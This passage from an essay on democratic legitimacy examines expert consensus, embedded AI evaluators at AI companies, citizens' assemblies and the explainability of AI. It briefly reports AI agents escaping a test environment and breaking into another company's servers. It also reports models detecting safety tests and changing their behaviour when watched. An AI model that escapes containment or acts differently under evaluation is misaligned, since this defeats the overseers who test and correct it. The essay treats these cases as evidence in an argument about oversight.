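In April 2010 Anderson applied the criteria to the question of whether human activity is warming the planet. Anderson searched the web and found a Wikipedia description of a survey of published papers. The researchers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming in 75 percent of the papers, took no position in the other 25 percent because those dealt with methods or the ancient climate, and rejected it in none. Among climatologists who actively published on climate change, 97 percent agreed that human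 activity contributed significantly to warming. Thirty-two national academies of science endorsed the theory.

Opponents had large numbers too, claiming 31,072 signatures on their Oregon Petition. Only 3,697 of the signers said they had a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth science. Scientific American sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher. Six of the 30 said they would not sign again.

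Anderson also compared how the two sides dealt with criticism. In 2003 two critics attacked a reconstruction of temperatures over the past thousand years. The US National Academy of Sciences investigated and found errors, but confirmed the substance of the result. One of the original researchers also corrected the errors in new work with better data, and other scientists found the same recent warming by different methods. Some opponents ignored all this and continued to allege fraud.

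A voter who follows these steps still has to trust Wikipedia's editors to describe the research fairly, though the links let readers check some of it. Climate change is also an easy case. Michael Fuerstein, another philosopher, objected that a similar search on whether tax cuts pay for themselves gives only confusing jargon. Anderson replied that there was a consensus on that question (at current American tax rates, they don't) and that knowledgeable citizens should have made it easy to find. The reply is reasonable, but laypeople's ability to judge then depends on someone else having summarized the evidence honestly.

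### An ability that people do not use

Anderson reported polls that seem to count against her argument. The share of Americans who thought claims about the seriousness of global warming were exaggerated rose from 30 percent in 2006 to 48 percent in 2010. Only half believed that most scientists thought warming was occurring, down from 65 percent. The wording of the questions may have overstated these doubts, since another survey in 2010 found that 74 percent agreed the earth had been warming.

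She blamed misleading news reports, the sorting of Americans into like-minded groups, and a habit of trusting experts who support one's own values. Dan Kahan and colleagues had tested this last explanation by showing people photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors. They then asked whether each was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert:

| What participants valued | Trusted authors who called the risk high | Trusted the same authors when they called it low |
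|---|---|---|
| Equality and community | 89 percent | 51 percent |
| Hierarchy and individualism | 23 percent | 86 percent |

All the participants could see the credentials, so a lack of information does not explain their disagreement. Many of them decided whether to trust the expert based on the expert's conclusion, but Anderson's method requires them to assess the expert before deciding whether to accept the conclusion.

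Anderson's best reply is that people can judge experts' credentials but social conditions discourage them from doing so. In 1998, just under half of Republicans and just under half of Democrats believed that warming was happening. By 2008, 76 percent of Democrats and 41 percent of Republicans believed it. Republicans presumably did not get worse at judging credentials in ten years, so their social conditions must have changed. Anderson suggested that journalists should state the facts before mentioning false claims, and that people who disagree should meet to discuss the evidence. She admitted that there had been little testing of such remedies.

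It is also debatable whether legitimacy requires people to use their ability to check the experts. If a fair opportunity to understand is enough for a patient's consent, as some philosophers think, then voters who could have checked the experts but didn't have still authorized the policy. That seems right, but it means an electorate that distrusts good scientists can legitimately choose a disastrous policy. The gap in opinion threatens the quality of public decisions more than the public's right to make them.

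### Experts with the same employer

A consensus is good evidence only if the experts could have disagreed. Suppose a layperson thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each expert gets such claims right four times out of five. One expert's word then raises the odds that the claim is true to 4 to 1. If three experts separately conclude that it is true, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. But if they all rely on the same company memo, the odds stay at 4 to 1 no matter how many experts agree.

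Experts with different employers can also share an interest. Anderson considered whether climate scientists were keeping sound dissenting papers out of the journals. If so, she argued, the dissenters could have published the rejected papers with the referees' comments and their own replies, and they had not. This argument works well for climate science, where dissenters own their work and can show it to anyone. It is much weaker where an employer owns the evidence, because a dissenter who leaves cannot legally take it along.

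### What agreement on facts leaves open

Anderson accepted that scientists have no special expertise in value judgements, and that citizens may criticize scientific theories for relying on bad ones. Dahl made a similar point about nuclear planners, whose knowledge of missiles gave them no better moral judgement than anyone else. Yet Anderson also wrote that anyone who acknowledged the danger of global warming would have to accept that limiting greenhouse gases was urgent, "on any credible moral principles". Even if that is true, people who accept the urgency can disagree about how much to spend now and who should pay.

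In Anderson's defence, she asked citizens to defer only on technical questions. Experts can respect this limit by making their advice conditional, for instance by estimating how far emissions must fall to keep warming below a level voters have chosen. But an expert who calls a risk "low" has often decided, without saying so, how much risk is acceptable.

### Where the experts on AI work

Suppose a voter wants to know whether AI is speeding up AI development, and whether this is dangerous. Much of the evidence is inside AI companies. Anderson's definition of expertise includes access to the evidence, but her eight levels of expertise don't measure that access. A famous professor could be at the top of her scale without having seen any of the relevant data.

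Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. It concludes that evaluators need to work inside AI companies.

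In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators who had expertise and held no equity in the company. It was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with more, including Hugging Face.

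A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms in more detail. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

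### A report with most of the evidence removed

METR published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR took no payment but accepted free use of AI, mostly to analyse data, so the evaluators themselves partly relied on AI.

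Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that its evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. For this assessment, the company could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, since speeding up rivals could increase the danger. But a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets could give the same reason, and readers of the redacted version can't tell which motive was behind the redactions.

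Such heavy redaction is avoidable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked.

Anthropic's record is mixed by Anderson's criterion of honesty. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement matched the company's best guess but left out much of its doubt. The public could learn about the omission because an outsider had read both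 versions.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version of another risk report. Anderson wanted laypeople to look for this kind of exchange.

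Gyges (2026) disputed METR's independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. The best reply is that METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, but these have had little consequence for the company so far, because METR still agreed that the risk was low. Nobody knows whether the arrangement would survive if METR found that Anthropic should stop a profitable project.

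### OpenAI's evaluators

In November OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the voluntary step and praised OpenAI's choice of partners, but agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise.

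The evaluators have published some of their own terms, Apollo in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They differ from METR's terms at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk teams | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
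| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about it | Whether a redaction is justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part. They will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but are not allowed to publish any results about it. This is a serious restriction if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks may arise while companies use models internally, long before release. Transluce will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

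### Three dismissals

Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization (recounted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

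*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not give details. The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They feared that how people had talked about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged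 open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the details that would settle it are confidential. Anderson would presumably tell them to suspend judgement. The two accounts may be partly compatible, if the researchers broke a rule while doing what they understood to be their job. Either way, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Apollo's terms also prevent it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes.

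### When trust can replace understanding

Trust can substitute for understanding only if people who work for different employers have access to the same evidence. The panel that investigated the blackout in Spain and Portugal, whose leaders came from unaffected grid operators, came fairly close to meeting this condition.

People should not be able to choose or dismiss their own examiners. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but the analogy fails on this point because bank examiners work for a public authority and the bank can't dismiss them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. A law could give AI evaluators a similar right to stay.

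Someone answerable to the public should read whatever a company redacts. Companies can have good reasons for secrecy, just as governments do for hiding submarines. A regulator or a committee of legislators could read the full report and announce whether the redacted evidence supported the published conclusions. The board committee that will receive Transluce's findings can't fill this role, because voters did not choose its members and can't remove them.

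Employees need to be able to talk to evaluators without risking their jobs, and a third party should decide whether someone has betrayed a confidence. OpenAI both made such an accusation and announced the verdict.

Experts should publish a plain summary of what they agree on, what they still dispute, and which of their conclusions depend on how much risk they think is acceptable. Voters can then decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

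If these conditions do not hold, a public can reasonably refuse a technology for now, or permit it while keeping the right to withdraw permission. Voters can tell whether the conditions hold without understanding how a company trains a model. They can start by finding out who appointed the evaluators and who has read the redacted pages.

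## Citizens' assemblies that study the question for everyone

Few voters have time to find out who appointed a company's evaluators or what the company removed from their report. A citizens' assembly hands that work to a small group of them. It is a body of citizens chosen by lot who study a question, deliberate and recommend an answer. Most assemblies work in roughly the same way:

1. Organizers contact many people at random and draw a panel from those who accept, so that it resembles the population in age, sex and region.
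2. The members read briefing material, ideally from people who disagree with one another.
3. They question experts and campaigners.
4. They discuss the subject in small groups, often with a facilitator who stops anyone from dominating.
5. They make recommendations to whoever convened them.

The lottery is meant to avoid the problem with GM Nation?, whose open meetings attracted people with strong opinions. But a lottery makes a panel representative only if the panel is large. Suppose 60 percent of the public would favour a technology if everyone studied it. A random panel of 16 would have a majority in favour only about 72 percent of the time, while a random panel of 471 would have one more than 99.999 percent of the time. People can also decline the invitation, and those who care about the subject are probably more likely to accept, which a larger panel doesn't correct.

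An assembly member who has read both sides, questioned the experts and voted yes has come about as close to informed consent as anyone can on a public question. But the members are only a sample of the public and consent only for themselves. Their decision binds nobody else unless a government or an electorate adopts it. Until then, it is evidence of what an informed public might decide, and better evidence than a modeller's prediction because real people had to make up their minds.

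### A citizens' court in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. Federal guidelines ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how securely they contained such material, and Harvard wanted a P3. Some of its biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a newspaper article (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

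The council also voted to create a review board. James Sullivan, Cambridge's city manager, explained in an August 1976 letter how he had picked its members. He decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the partisans would try to sway the neutrals. He also excluded scientists, because the dispute had begun among them and nearly everyone who knew the subject had an opinion on it. He instead chose residents "from different walks of life", including a nurse, a structural engineer and a businessman who had once been mayor. Sullivan picked the members himself rather than by lottery, and Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, warned that this method works only if the officials doing the picking are well disposed.

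The board heard 75 hours of testimony over four months. According to Scheffler, it acted as a citizens' court and wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research would be safe for the city. One member, Sheldon Krimsky, wrote that scientists who called the research free of risk often lacked hard data and "argued from analogy". The board did not need training in biology to notice this reliance on analogy.

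In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under stricter rules than the federal ones. P3 experiments would have to use a weak strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that the board impressed both George Wald, a biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported it. Meselson's one reservation was that the rules would have been safe enough for P4 experiments. The council put the recommendations into an ordinance. The National Library of Medicine notes that the city also required the universities' biohazard committees to include members representing laboratory technicians.

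The rules did not drive research away. By 2024 some ninety communities in Greater Boston had their own regulations, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology. Scheffler argues that companies came to prefer towns with rules because investors knew what to expect there.

The board wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify putting the public at risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". Strictly speaking, only eight people in a city of about 100,000 had become informed. The elected council gave the permission, and it could have rejected the board's advice.

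### Denmark makes it routine

The Danish Board of Technology, which Denmark's parliament set up in the 1980s, held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and farming. In the format the board developed, about 15 laypeople spent two weekends learning about a subject, writing their own questions and helping to choose the experts who would answer them. They then questioned the experts in public for several days and wrote a report. The experts could correct only factual mistakes in it. The panel was too small to measure public opinion, so the conferences aimed for recommendations that every member could support.

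Members of parliament attended the conferences and sometimes acted on the results. After the 1987 conference, parliament kept projects on modifying animals out of its first biotechnology research programme. But the board depended on politicians for its existence as well as its influence. It lost its state funding in 2012 and carried on as a private foundation.

Britain's Science Museum copied the format in November 1994, with money from a public research council. Sixteen laypeople gave plant biotechnology qualified support and asked for clear labels on genetically modified food. No minister had commissioned the advice or promised to respond to it. Two years later, modified soya arrived from America, mostly without the labels the panel had wanted.

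### 471 South Koreans and two reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after saying he would cancel two unfinished nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They were 29.5 percent complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won, or $1.4 billion, according to Nuclear Engineering International. He let a panel of citizens decide whether to finish them. The builder estimated that pausing construction for three months would cost about another 100 billion won, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

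A state commission polled about 20,000 people by telephone and invited 500 of them to take part, as The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) describes. Participedia, an online catalogue of such projects, records that 478 came to the first meeting. They later received a 70-page book in which the commission explained the procedure and the science, and each side wrote a chapter putting its own case. The panel spent three days together in October, and 471 people voted at the end. The commission had asked for their opinions along the way:

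| | First poll | Start of the final meeting | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume building | 36.6% | 44.7% | 59.5% |
| Stop for good | 27.6% | 30.7% | 40.5% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | 24.6% | Not an option |

The apparent large swing towards the reactors came mainly from undecided people making up their minds, and they split in much the same way as everyone else. Among people who had an opinion at the start, 57 percent already wanted to resume, and the final vote was only slightly higher. Some individuals did change sides. *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project* (Jung, 2017) quotes the head of the commission as saying that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their views.

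The panel also answered the broader question of how much South Korea should rely on nuclear power. Power Magazine reports that 53.2 percent wanted less reliance, 35.5 percent wanted no change and 9.7 percent wanted more.

Moon had promised to respect the outcome, according to Aju Business Daily, and he let construction resume. He kept his wider plan to phase out nuclear power, which his successor reversed in 2022. The panel's vote counted as public authorization because an elected president had committed to it beforehand and voters could still hold his party responsible for the decision.

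### What became of the assemblies on AI

In 2024 fraudsters in Taiwan were advertising scams with AI-generated images of well-known people, such as the technology executive Jensen Huang. The digital ministry, then under Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what should be done. *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, Tang's website, says thousands of people volunteered and a lottery picked 447. They met online in 44 groups of about ten. An AI system in each group displayed transcripts and prompted quiet members to speak. A group could put forward a proposal only if all its members could live with it, a rule Tang calls "Consent, if not consensus".

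The assembly asked the government to label unsigned advertisements as probable scams, make platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes, and slow down any service that refused to comply. Tang reports that 85 percent of members agreed and the rest said they could accept the package. Parliament passed a law with support from several parties, and within a year advertisements impersonating people had fallen by 94 percent.

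Of the assemblies on AI, this one has the strongest case for having changed a law. But the account comes from the minister who convened it, and the fall in advertisements is better evidence that the law worked than that the assembly did. Fraud was also an easy subject, since hardly anyone defends it. Tang says the ministry has since held assemblies on other risks, including the government's own use of AI, to decide the terms on which AI systems may enter Taiwan.

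AI companies have mostly preferred surveys and short forums. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, reviews their record. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, collected principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans. They trained a test model on these principles and found it less biased in some respects than Anthropic's standard model. Yet a small internal team, with a few outside experts, wrote the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks OpenAI never followed it up on a scale that matched the company's reach. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and later held two smaller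 forums on generative AI.

The companies set the questions for these exercises and remained free to ignore the answers. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a scale of "democracy levels" for judging such efforts, and a survey that a company may disregard would rank near the bottom of any reasonable scale of this kind. Campaigners want governments to go further. In July 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations for bringing citizens' deliberation into the next global dialogue on AI governance. A global citizens' assembly was already being organized by March 2025, but Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, noted that it would deal with climate change first.

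### The stag hunt

Landemore and Tang, with Andrew Sorota, argued for governing AI through randomly selected citizens in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both said that the most advanced AI was developing too fast, yet neither could safely slow down alone. Landemore and Tang responded in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), proposing that a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of AI companies and national governments, could help the two companies slow down together.

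They compared the race to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts the others will stay. The stag stands for a pace slow enough for safety, and the hare for a temporary lead.

Suppose a share of the stag is worth S to each hunter and a hare is worth h. If p is the probability that all the others stay, a hunter does better to wait when p × S is greater than h. If a share of the stag is worth twice as much as a hare, p has to be above one half. With four other hunters who decide independently, each must be about 84 percent likely to stay, because 0.84 to the fourth power is roughly one half. Small doubts about each of the others can therefore lead hunters to give up on the stag even when they would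 all prefer to hunt it together.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the racers need assurance more than coercion, including a way to verify that rivals have slowed down and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators who work at a company's invitation and apply the company's own risk thresholds cannot reassure its competitors, let alone a foreign government. The assembly is supposed to be more credible because it belongs to none of the racers.

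The analogy holds only if everyone prefers the stag. A government that would most like to race ahead while its rivals slow down is in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. It would race even if it were assured that its rivals had slowed down. Landemore and Tang reply in effect that the government in the lead might be ruined too, but this would persuade only governments that think the danger is serious. The assembly might have to convince the others of the danger before its assurances were any use.

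The assembly's members also couldn't inspect an AI model themselves, and would depend on evaluators whose evidence a company might redact. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies can develop norms about safety and responsibility but are badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which takes specialist knowledge and may involve dangerous information. On that basis, it would be sensible for the assembly to decide in advance how much risk should trigger a slowdown, and for evaluators to report when a model reaches that point.

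No court would enforce the result. In an essay a month earlier, Landemore had compared a global constitution for AI to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many signatories violate but campaigners and governments still invoke. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or chips. But other governments would have to impose those penalties, so the assembly would still depend on some of the governments it was meant to be independent of.

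### Lafont and blind deference

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to letting assemblies decide for everyone else. A lottery produces a panel that thinks much as the public does, but study and deliberation are supposed to change the members' minds. By the end they no longer think like the public, which has not heard the arguments that changed them. Anyone who tells the public to accept the result is asking for blind deference.

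People defer to parliaments as well, but they choose representatives partly for their opinions and can remove them. Assembly members have made no promises to the public and go home when the assembly ends. Giving an assembly the final say would therefore be closer to guardianship than to delegation, which requires that the people given authority stay answerable for it. The members would not, however, claim the special wisdom that usually justifies guardianship.

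One reply is that deference is not blind if outsiders can judge how trustworthy the panel is. They can check how the organizers selected its members, who briefed them and whether both sides accepted the procedure. They can also find out how people like themselves responded. For a South Korean who opposed the reactors and was not on the panel, the breakdown by starting opinion would be more useful than the overall 59.5 percent majority. She would have good reason to reconsider if most members who began as opponents had ended up in favour, but much less reason if nearly all of them had stayed opposed.

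Lafont could accept all this and still answer that people can have a reason to reconsider without having a reason to obey. That seems right, and it means an assembly can't authorize a technology on its own. She does think assemblies are useful for prompting public debate and challenging decisions that informed people would reject. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects more broadly that research on AI and democracy concentrates on these temporary bodies and neglects the lasting publics that shape how people act together.

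Landemore would ideally combine assemblies with referendums, which answers much of the objection because everyone gets to decide. Ireland has tried this on questions unrelated to technology. In 2018 two-thirds of voters followed an assembly's advice to end the constitutional ban on abortion. Voters were evidently not deferring blindly, since in 2024 they rejected two amendments on family and care that had grown out of another assembly's work, although the government had changed the wording.

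### Who sets the question

Whoever writes an assembly's question can influence the answer. The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* complained that asking South Koreans whether to finish two reactors invited the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of spending more because one has already spent a lot. It added that most panel members had grown up hearing that nuclear power was the future. The complaint about cost is only partly fair. Money already spent is no reason to continue, but the panel could properly consider that a reactor 30 percent complete costs less to finish than a new one costs to build. The larger problem is that the debate had barely covered the future of nuclear power as a whole, so members answered that broader question having studied it much less than the question about the two reactors.

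Cambridge asked its board only about public health. Park and Thacher regretted that the board did not examine who stood to gain from the research or what alternatives the city was ignoring. Organizers can reduce this problem by letting members add to the question. Danish panels wrote their own questions, and the Cambridge board went beyond its instructions by urging the federal government to extend its guidelines to industry.

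The choice of experts matters as much. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 citizens to select constitutions for AI models. The members would first spend three months being briefed from materials compiled by experts in government and industry, so people who build the technology would help to prepare the citizens who judge it. South Korea's approach of giving each side a chapter is safer. Park and Thacher likewise thought the Cambridge board had kept its independence partly because dissenting scientists and technicians were available to testify. Equal space can mislead when nearly all experts agree, though, so a briefing should also report how many experts hold each view.

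Assemblies often lack power. France's climate convention of 150 citizens made 149 proposals, and *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which argues for wider use of such bodies, says that more than 60 percent are now policy. But in 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. A government can commit beforehand to accept an assembly's decision, as Moon did, but the more power an assembly has, the stronger Lafont's objection becomes. A government could avoid this conflict by committing only to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date and give reasons for any it rejects.

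### If AI writes the briefing

AI already helps run assemblies. In Taiwan's 2024 assembly, a language model merged the proposals from all 44 groups. In November 2026, the Taiwan Foundation for Democracy had AI agents chair the tables at a forum on whether to allow mobile phones in schools, according to 王 (2026), in *台灣民主基金會舉辦「AI審議」論壇 嘗試以人工智慧代理人擔任桌長*. The agents had to run the discussion fairly and keep track of where people agreed.

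Landemore would go further and use the AI companies' chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months, with slower human assemblies correcting the result later. She admits that the models are not neutral. The Economist compared 25 of them with surveys from 88 countries and found that their answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person surveyed, in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society. Such a model could distort a summary without including anything false.

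Automating a briefing is riskier than automating a summary. Members can notice when a summary misrepresents what they said, but they are less able to spot errors in a briefing because they read it to learn about a subject they don't know. In South Korea, each side wrote its own case and had good reason to expose mistakes in the other's. If one AI model wrote both cases, the same bias or omission could appear in each, so agreement between them wouldn't be independent evidence that either was right. The model might also be more persuasive than any human author.

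Some safeguards are fairly simple. Each side could approve its own chapter, whoever drafted it, and the organizers could publish the instructions they gave the AI. They could also give a randomly chosen half of the panel a briefing written by people. With 471 members, a gap of more than about nine percentage points between the two halves' votes would be unlikely to arise by chance. The test could show that the briefing had changed the vote but not which version was more accurate, and it could miss smaller effects.

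A more drastic proposal is to have AI stand in for the citizens as well. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticize such simulations for replacing participation with a representation of it. Any consent obtained from a simulated panel would be only hypothetical.

These safeguards rely on human experts who can tell the panel what is wrong with a bad briefing. If only AI could explain an AI-run system, an assembly studying it would have no such experts.

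## Explanations that only AI can give

If no human expert can explain an AI-run system, whether the public could authorize it depends on what citizens need explained and whether they have good reason to believe an AI's explanation.

### Secrets, technicalities and systems nobody can follow

A system can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because laypeople lack the training to follow it, or because no human can follow it. Jenna Burrell drew much the same distinction for algorithms. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) adapted it to how governments and companies oversee AI.

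Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The public can't see how it works, mainly because its owner treats the method as a trade secret, and a law requiring disclosure could change that. Rost describes COMPAS as a statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess and that predicts about as well as untrained volunteers do. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal, few citizens could have made sense of the voltage records, but a panel of engineers could, and it published an account.

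Disclosure and expertise are not enough to explain a system that has learned its own rules. Engineers run a procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters, often billions of numbers, until its outputs fit the training examples; they do not write its rules themselves. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, points out that researchers can describe in general how such networks operate, but not why a particular one works as well as it does. If a company published every parameter, the system would no longer be secret, but it would be just as hard to understand.

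These forms of opacity often occur together, which can give companies an excuse. A company may be right that nobody understands its model and still be hiding training data, instructions to the model and test results that people could read. Rost adds another form, which arises when a system reacts to its examiners. Some recent models detect safety tests with close to 80 percent accuracy and adjust their behaviour, so even an examiner with full access may not know how the models would behave in ordinary use.

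### How it happened, and why it was allowed

Suppose the AI that runs a city's water supply lowers the pressure in one district overnight. A mechanism explanation would trace the steps from the sensor readings through the network's calculations to the command that closed a valve. A justifying explanation would give the reasons and rules that make the decision acceptable to the residents. For example, the city's rules might allow lower pressure to prevent a burst main, as long as hospitals are exempt and the districts take turns.

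Residents who want to know whether the city treated them fairly mostly need the justification, but it has to be true of what the system did. Lazar's example is Robodebt, an automated system that sent thousands of Australians demands to repay welfare benefits. It averaged people's income over time, so someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and then claimed benefits for the next six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight of the year, including while claiming. An official could have truthfully said that people who receive too much must pay it back. That would have justified collecting real debts but concealed that some of the debts were false.

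Lazar calls an account a "mere justification" if it shows that a decision was permissible without showing how anyone reached it. To rule out another Robodebt, someone has to confirm that the system applied the rule in the justification, and they need at least a partial explanation of how the system works to do that. A lawyer with a calculator could check Robodebt this way, but perhaps nobody could check a large neural network.

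### A duty owed to the whole public

Lazar's case for explanation starts from the power that people exercise through AI. Governments already use it to allocate welfare, and companies use it to decide who gets credit. People who govern others this way should follow rules that limit their power and have authority from the people they govern. The public can enforce those rules, or take back that authority, only if it can tell what the powerful are doing. Those in power must therefore be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether they are acting legitimately.

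Lazar considers a town that uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables and keeps no record of whom it picked. A stranger who claims to be a constable tells you to pick up some litter. Lazar argues that the stranger has no authority over you because neither of you can show that the claim is true, and that the town has failed to give any authority to its constables. Lazar also compares authorization to consent, and doubts that either has much moral effect when people don't know what they are permitting.

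The duty to explain is owed mainly to the political community and not just to the person a decision affects. It does not require an explanation of every decision, only the ability to give one on demand, and citizens do not have to follow the mathematics. Applied to the water supply, Lazar's requirements come to something like this:

| What citizens need to know | The question in the water case | Who could answer it |
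|---|---|---|
| Which rules the system applies | When may it lower the pressure? | The council that adopted the rules |
| What evidence it uses | Does it look at unpaid bills as well as pipe sensors? | Engineers who control the inputs |
| Whether it treats like cases alike | Would a richer district with the same pipes have kept its pressure? | Anyone who can rerun the system with the district changed |
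| Whether the decision is robust | Would a slightly different sensor reading have reversed it? | Anyone who can rerun the system |
| Whether it responds to causes | Did it react to a weak pipe, or to something that often accompanies weak pipes? | Perhaps only another AI |
| Who is responsible | Who approved the system and chose the contractor? | The city's records |

Lazar thinks a community that relies on models scientists themselves can't understand has less control over its own life, even if the models' decisions all turn out well. Similarly, a person who lives by an astrologer's advice and happens to prosper is less self-determining than one who makes the same choices and knows why they were right.

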